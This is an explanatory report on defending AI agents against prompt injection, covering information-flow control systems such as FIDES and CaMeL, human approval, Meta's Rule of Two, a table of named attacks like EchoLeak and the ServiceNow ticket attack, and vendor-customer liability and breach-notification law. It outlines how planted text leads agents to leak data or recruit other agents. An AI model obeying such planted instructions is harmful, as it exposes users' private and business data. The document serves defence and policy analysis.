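A simple control on outgoing data checks where the data is going, but not what it is or who influenced the decision to send it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent in a restricted environment that permits outgoing email. Planted text can still make the agent put sensitive data in a plausible email, because the restriction only determines whether the agent can send email at all.

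### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Ordinary software outside the model checks those labels before allowing an action, so it blocks a forbidden email even if planted text gets the model to request one.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system of this kind called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. Its confidentiality label is a set of permitted readers. Suppose Dana, the purchasing director and the sawmill may read the current contract, but only Dana and the director may read the memo with the price ceiling. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two sets of readers, a text based on both documents may go only to people who belong to both sets:

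*S* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ = {Dana, director}

The software permits a message only if all its recipients *R* are in *S*, the set of those allowed to read the text (*R* ⊆ *S*). The sawmill isn't in *S*, so the software refuses to send it a reply based on the memo, whether the model wrote that reply because of a planted instruction or by mistake.

A separate integrity label records whether data is trusted. Dana's request is trusted and the sawmill's email isn't. Once the model has read both, the software treats everything the model writes as untrusted and refuses any action with serious consequences that depends on untrusted text. Used alone, this rule makes an assistant nearly useless for office work, because the assistant can't send anything after reading an email from outside.

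FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to summarise the sawmill's email and send the summary to the purchasing director. The work then goes as follows:

1. The planning model, which has seen only Dana's request, asks for the email.
2. The software stores the email's text and gives the planning model a placeholder, such as "email 1".
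3. The planning model asks a second model to summarise "email 1". The second model reads the text but has no tools, and the software stores its summary under another placeholder.
4. The planning model asks to send that summary to the director.
5. The software checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send a message or the choice of recipient, and that the director may read the summary. It then replaces the placeholder with the summary and sends it.

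The sawmill's hidden sentence can spoil the summary, for instance by making it blank, but it can't add a recipient or start a search for the memo. Some tasks depend on what an email says, such as creating a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. For these, FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to "yes" or "no" and show it to the planning model, since neither can contain an instruction.

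CaMeL, the two-model design that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested on groups of agents, works on the same principle. Its planning model writes a short program from the user's request before anything reads outside text. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the company's rules. A company can add CaMeL without changing the underlying model. The programs are written in a restricted form of Python, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises because some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance how data will flow.

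### What the guarantee costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with 36 attacks. Using GPT-4o, an ordinary agent let 152 injections succeed. FIDES allowed 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with the same rules also allowed none, so the main benefit of FIDES is that the agent can still do some of its work under those rules. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

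| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with rules. But if a company has no such rules now, its agent would go from completing 84% of tasks to 50%, on a simple average of the four settings. Much of the loss came from GPT-4o mishandling placeholders. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less.

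Even a better model can't complete every task under FIDES, because some tasks conflict with its rules. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment. FIDES blocked these tasks, as intended, because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In the test, the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the attacks used, so they couldn't miss one. A company would have to label years of mail, files and records without knowing where the next attack will come from. It could copy the list of permitted readers from existing file permissions, but any mistakes in those permissions would carry over. If a salary spreadsheet were open to all staff, its label would let every employee read it, though the rule would still stop the agent from sending it to an outsider.

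The confidentiality rule covers data that an agent sends directly, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the order of the agent's tool calls may still infer a little from its choices. Labels can also get lost when one agent passes work to another, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found with CaMeL.

In July 2025 Microsoft listed FIDES among its research projects rather than the protections in its products. None of the fixes that vendors have described for the attacks in earlier sections uses labels of this kind. One plausible reason is that such rules would stop the assistant from completing some tasks, and the vendor would have to explain this to customers.

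### Asking a person first

When a rule can't settle a decision, a vendor can leave it to the user. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft calls this a very effective safeguard, though a less convenient one. If Dana reads the draft and sees her firm's price ceiling in it, she can delete it.

OpenAI's tests suggest that telling a model when to ask for approval is a weaker control than having the software always require it. In simulated workplace applications, OpenAI gave its models a written policy on when to seek approval. With the policy, the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol sent data where it shouldn't fell from 14.1% to 8.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The tasks were difficult because of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the results don't measure resistance to planted text.

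Approval fails if people stop reading the requests. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which users who see too many requests approve them automatically. An employee who approves 80 legitimate drafts a day has little reason to check the next one for a stranger's email address. Approval can also fail because the request looks normal, as in PipeLeak, or because the person approving it is the attacker, as in BodySnatcher.

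Many attacks involve no step that a user would be asked to approve. EchoLeak leaked data when the browser automatically fetched an image, so requiring approval only for emails and changes to records would not have stopped it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a way to decide which agents need supervision. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

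- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change data or communicate externally.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two limits an unsupervised agent to two of three properties in a session. These are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change data or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also counts changes to data, so it covers sabotage as well as theft. It would also have flagged the agents in the ServiceNow ticket attack.

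Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to comply. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked. An agent can also switch between these restrictions during a session. For example, it might search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

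The security company Evoke Security (2025) objects that these options either make the agent less useful or shift the burden to a user who may not check properly. Meta concedes much of this. It says that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule poorly suits agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that sorts mail overnight for Dana's firm is an example.

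A list of trusted senders also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker may get into a listed supplier's mail account. The rule is still useful because a company can apply it before buying or building an agent, knowing only what the agent reads, what it can reach and what it can do.

### Which defence would have stopped which attack?

The table applies these defences to seven of the attacks in earlier sections. Nobody has rerun the attacks with all the defences in place, so the entries are inferences from the published accounts, except for the known effects of vendors' filters and fixes. They assume that the data was labelled correctly. In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES didn't apply its rules to answers shown to the user, so it would need to check those answers too to stop an attack that hides data in them.

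| Attack | Filters and model training | Narrower reach | Exit controls | Information-flow control | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft's classifier missed it | Smaller loss only | Yes, by blocking outside images and links | Yes, if it also checked answers | No, the image loaded by itself |
| SearchLeak | Marking outside text wouldn't have helped, as the instruction was in the user's link | Smaller loss only | Yes, by blocking outside images | Yes, if it also checked answers | No, the image loaded by itself |
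| ShadowLeak | The agent refused early versions but not the last | No, the user had asked about the same mailbox | Yes, OpenAI's fix stopped it | Yes | Only if the user checked every address |
| ForcedLeak | Unknown | Yes, if the agent could read only the lead in question | Yes, with a sound list of addresses | Yes, if it also checked answers | No, the image loaded by itself |
| PipeLeak | Unknown | Yes, if the agent could read only the lead in question | Only with limits on email | Yes | Yes, if the employee read the draft closely |
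| Zenity's email to a Copilot Studio agent | Microsoft's later fix, probably classifiers, stopped the published emails | Yes, if the agent could read only the sender's own records | Only with a list of approved recipients | Yes | Yes, but the agent could no longer work unattended |
| ServiceNow ticket attack | ServiceNow's filter missed it | Yes, if the agents could read only the ticket in question | No, the data stayed in ServiceNow | Yes, if labels survived the handover between agents | Yes, if the administrator noticed the copying |

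## Who answers for a leak, the vendor or the customer?

If a hijacked agent at Dana's furniture firm emails 6,000 customers' addresses to a stranger, the vendor may be the only one able to fix the fault. But the firm will probably have to warn the customers, and its contract with the vendor may leave it with most of the cost. Vendors' published guides divide the work of preventing such a leak between vendor and customer, but they don't determine who pays for one.

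### How the vendors divide the work

A company that runs software on its own machines has to secure everything, from the building to the data. When it rents software in the cloud, the provider takes over part of that work, an arrangement vendors call the shared responsibility model. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the provider of a finished online product secures the application and everything beneath it, while the customer is always responsible for its data, user accounts, devices and settings. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, warns executives in its guidance on cloud services, "You can't outsource risk". According to NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), customer and provider are both accountable.

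Microsoft divides responsibility for AI among three layers, which are the platform that runs the model, the application that gathers data and calls tools, and employees' use of the application. In its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for Copilot's "full application stack", including the model, the safety systems and the governance of plugins. But its guide for public-sector and other regulated customers describes data governance, connectors and agents as shared responsibilities, and assigns the customer responsibility for any connector that Microsoft didn't build.

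Salesforce's customers have more to do because they design their own agents. According to Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents*, the company secures the platform and supplies safeguards such as limits on an agent's topics. The administrator decides what data the agent can access, what it can do and which actions require the user to sign in. Salesforce's *Security as a Shared Responsibility Between Provider and Customer* distinguishes built-in security and free settings from add-on products that cost extra, such as Shield.

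ServiceNow promises in *Agentic AI security and governance* that its agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define". It supplies access controls and a filter called Now Assist Guardian, and expects customers to deploy and configure the agents safely.

| Part of the agent | What the vendor does | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplies, runs and updates it | Picks one, if the vendor offers a choice |
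| Filters | Builds and runs them | Turns on optional ones and checks the input to agents it builds |
| Defaults | Sets them | Reviews them and changes unsuitable ones |
| Permissions | Enforces them | Decides what each person and agent can open |
| Agent's instructions | Writes those of ready-made assistants | Writes those of agents it builds or adapts |

Responsibility for default settings is the hardest to assign. Under this model, a customer is responsible for its settings even if the vendor chose them and nobody at the customer has ever looked at them.

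### Whose job is it to stop planted text?

Microsoft includes prompt injection among the risks that customers need to address, through input validation, access controls and monitoring. This is reasonable advice for a company writing its own application. A company that buys Copilot can restrict permissions and watch the logs, but it can't insert its own check between Copilot's retrieval and the model. It also can't control the underlying weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists prompt injection among the vulnerabilities that agents inherit from their language models.

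The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the vendor a larger share of the responsibility. In a finished product, the customer answers for what its own users type. The application's developer answers for the system prompt, the retrieved documents, and the prompts the agent uses to plan its work and call tools. The framework counts Microsoft Copilot and ServiceNow's agents as finished products, so it would make Microsoft responsible for dealing with the sawmill's hidden sentence once Copilot retrieves it. If Dana's firm builds its own agent on a rented platform, the firm shares responsibility for retrieved documents with the platform's provider.

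CoSAI also works through an attack in which planted or typed instructions make a public chatbot reveal personal data from a database:

- The model's provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform's provider answers for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application's developer answers for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
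- The company using the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and responding to the incident.

The example shows that several parties can each have failed at something, and that it is hard to follow CoSAI's principle that every component should have exactly one accountable party. The developer's access controls and the company's decision about what the chatbot may access are almost the same thing, and CoSAI's summary table marks much of the customer's part in a finished product as "Shared".

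The division of accountability also changes as agents become more independent. CoSAI holds the user's organisation primarily accountable when a person starts every action. When an agent works under supervision, accountability for its behaviour moves to the application's developer. Once a person steps in only for exceptions, the provider of the agent platform shares that accountability. The organisation still has to decide what the agent may do alone. An agent that sorts mail overnight at Dana's firm would therefore make more parties accountable than one that drafts replies for her to approve.

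### A flaw that only the vendor can fix

EchoLeak is the easiest case because Microsoft ran every control that failed. Dana's firm could have reduced the possible loss by tightening its permissions, but it could not have fixed Copilot.

ForcedLeak began in the same way, since only Salesforce could deal with the expired domain. But after the fix, administrators now approve any further addresses their agents need, which gives customers more control and more of the blame for the next leak. If a stranger later buys a domain that Dana's firm approved, Salesforce can reply that the firm put it on the list.

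### A default the customer could have changed

AppOmni used a ticket to make one ServiceNow agent recruit another. ServiceNow replied that this behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* adds that ServiceNow said it wouldn't make changes, a statement that isn't in AppOmni's account.

Much of the support for ServiceNow's position comes from AppOmni, which reported that settings under the customer's control "entirely enabled" the attack. A customer can guard against it by requiring a person to approve any tool that changes records or sends email. Another setting can force all of an agent's tools to run without approval, but ServiceNow leaves it off by default. Customers also buy these agents partly so that the agents can help each other, and an administrator knows better than ServiceNow which ones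 should work together.

The case against ServiceNow is that administrators can't be expected to manage a feature they don't know about. ServiceNow groups agents automatically, often "without users realizing it", according to AppOmni. Most administrators don't know about the components that manage this grouping. A safer default would also protect those who don't read the warning in the documentation. ServiceNow's own filter, which detects and logs injection attempts by default according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, didn't stop the attack either.

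Customers also have little independent evidence for judging the defaults. The AI Agent Index found a programme for reporting flaws in ServiceNow's agents, but no published safety evaluations and no outside testing.

ServiceNow's argument is strong where a customer has chosen to let a powerful tool run unsupervised. It would be weaker if the ready-made record agent ran unsupervised by default, and AppOmni doesn't specify whether it did. AppOmni has the better argument about the automatic grouping. ServiceNow could keep the feature and leave new agents undiscoverable until an administrator allows other agents to use them, which would add one step for each customer.

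Calling a behavior "intended" also affects what help customers get. ServiceNow treated BodySnatcher as a flaw, so it issued a fix, and the flaw got a public CVE number. For the ticket attack, which relied on behavior ServiceNow called intended, customers got clearer documentation and had to work out for themselves whether their agents were exposed.

### The customer's own oversharing

If someone in personnel saves a salary spreadsheet on a site open to all staff, that is the customer's mistake under the vendors' model. Copilot's search applies the site's existing permissions, as Microsoft promised.

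Microsoft has some responsibility because it describes data governance as shared: the customer configures the controls and Microsoft enforces them. When Copilot summarised labelled emails in early 2026, customers had configured their controls, but Microsoft failed to enforce them. Microsoft also chose to build a search index that customers can't turn off, which made old permission mistakes easier to exploit. It therefore has good reason to help find those mistakes, but only the customer can decide who needs access to a file such as a salary spreadsheet.

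A real leak could easily combine these faults. An attack like EchoLeak might get past Microsoft's filter and then take salary data that the firm had left unrestricted. CoSAI asks which controls failed and who has to repair each one, but it doesn't say how the two companies should split the costs. It leaves liability to the law and to contracts, and advises customers to make sure their contracts cover it.

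### What the contract covers

Contracts for cloud business software commonly cap what the vendor must pay, often at the fees for the previous twelve months. They also tend to exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap for data breaches.

Suppose Dana's firm pays £25 a month for each of 300 Copilot licences, or £90,000 a year, under a contract with such a cap. The sawmill learns her price ceiling, and the firm pays an extra £160,000 for timber. Even if the vendor accepted all the blame, the firm would bear at least £70,000 of the loss. It might recover nothing, because the vendor could argue that overpaying a supplier is an indirect loss.

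An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or losses. Microsoft (2024) promises to defend business customers if a third party sues them for copyright infringement over Copilot or its output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. The customer must have used Microsoft's guardrails and content filters. The promise covers only copyright claims, so it wouldn't help a firm whose customers sued over their leaked addresses.

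Other AI terms mostly restrict what the customer may do. According to Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns*, a person has to make the final decision on legal or other important matters. Microsoft forbids customers from intentionally bypassing Copilot's safety filters or trying to manipulate its system prompt. An email planted by an outsider isn't an intentional act by the customer, so being attacked wouldn't in itself break Microsoft's rule. But a security team that wants to plant test instructions in its own company's mail should check the terms first. ServiceNow lets customers run a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, once a year on a copy of their system that isn't in live use.

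### Who has to report a leak?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Dana's firm is the controller of its customers' addresses. Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce's *Security Perspective on the Shared Responsibility Model* all call the vendor a "data processor". Controllers and processors must both take security measures appropriate to the risk, so a firm can't meet its duty just by choosing a well-known vendor.

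Under the GDPR, a controller has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If Salesforce discovered a theft of customer records belonging to Dana's firm, it would report to the firm, and the firm would report to the regulator. The firm is British, but the UK's version of the GDPR has the same deadline.

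In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the rules on reporting breaches as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Companies would have 96 hours to notify the regulator, and would have to do so only for breaches likely to put people at high risk. The change needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and it wouldn't alter British law.

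Regulators can also fine a software supplier that acts as a processor, not just its customers. In March 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million after a ransomware attack, because the company hadn't required a second proof of identity on all its accounts. The case didn't involve an AI agent.

In the chatbot ruling that CoSAI cites, a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot gave wrong information about its bereavement policy. The ruling suggests that a company will struggle to deny responsibility for what its agent tells the public. But no outsider had tampered with the chatbot, so the tribunal didn't have to decide who is responsible for a hijacked one.

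The United States has no single breach law for all companies. Each state has its own, and most cover particular combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number. A leak of only names and postal addresses might not require notice. Health providers and insurers must tell patients about a breach of unsecured medical information within 60 days of discovering it. Under rules from 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

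### Where a hijacked agent fits poorly

Under the GDPR, a processor may normally use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. A hijacked assistant uses that data on an outsider's instructions. Dana's firm could therefore argue that the vendor's software acted outside the firm's instructions, which can make a processor liable for damage. The vendor could reply that Dana's question started the assistant's work and that her firm chose to let it read outside mail. Both arguments seem plausible. The law treats an instruction as having a known author, but the author may be unclear in the sequence of tokens the model processes.

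To meet the deadline, a company also has to be able to tell when it has become aware of a breach. European regulators take awareness to mean reasonable certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. A record that Copilot opened a customer list for Dana looks like ordinary work to Priya, the administrator. If she then finds hidden instructions in an email and long image requests in the web gateway's logs, the 72 hours have probably begun. She may still not know whether the attacker got 375 addresses or none. The GDPR allows a firm to report in stages, so she doesn't have to finish her investigation first, but the firm may end up warning thousands of people whose details never left its systems.

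Many US state laws depend on whether someone acquired the data without authorisation. An incident in which an agent retrieved social security numbers but failed to send them might not meet that test. If the logs show what the agent retrieved but not what it sent, the company has to make a legal decision without knowing whether anyone acquired the data.

Some damaging leaks fall outside these privacy laws. The ceiling of £420 per cubic metre isn't personal data, so leaking it wouldn't require a GDPR notice. The firm might owe someone notice under a contract, but otherwise it could keep the leak secret. This is another reason public records may show few thefts of business secrets through AI agents.

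### Are customers told about repaired flaws?

Public vulnerability numbers, such as EchoLeak's CVE-2025-32711, help administrators see which programs need an update. When Microsoft fixes Copilot on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so a vendor may see little reason to publish a number.

Customers may need to know about a flaw even after the vendor has fixed it. EchoLeak got a public record about a month after the full fix, but the flaw that left gaps in Copilot's audit log never got one. Microsoft had no plans to tell customers that their old logs might be incomplete.

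Breach law doesn't fill this gap. The GDPR requires a processor to report breaches of personal data, but an unexploited flaw isn't a breach, so a vendor that repairs a flaw and finds no sign of theft may owe its customers no notice under that law. The customer may have evidence that the vendor lacks. Microsoft might see nothing odd in a request from its Teams service, while Priya could recognise the email that caused it. But she has no reason to look if nobody tells her about the flaw, and the firm may have deleted its logs by the time a researcher publishes the details.

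Vendors should notify customers after repairing a flaw that could have exposed customers' records or damaged their logs. They have reason to wait until the repair, since publishing details earlier could help attackers, and to leave out small flaws, which are so numerous that administrators would soon stop reading the notices. A useful notice would give the dates when the flaw was open, the products and settings affected, and the traces an attack would have left. ShareLeak's public record was too vague for an administrator to know what to check.

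CoSAI recommends that model providers publish their vulnerabilities and that platform providers notify customers of incidents. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for these notices in its contract. A small furniture maker will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms and rely on researchers to publish what they find.
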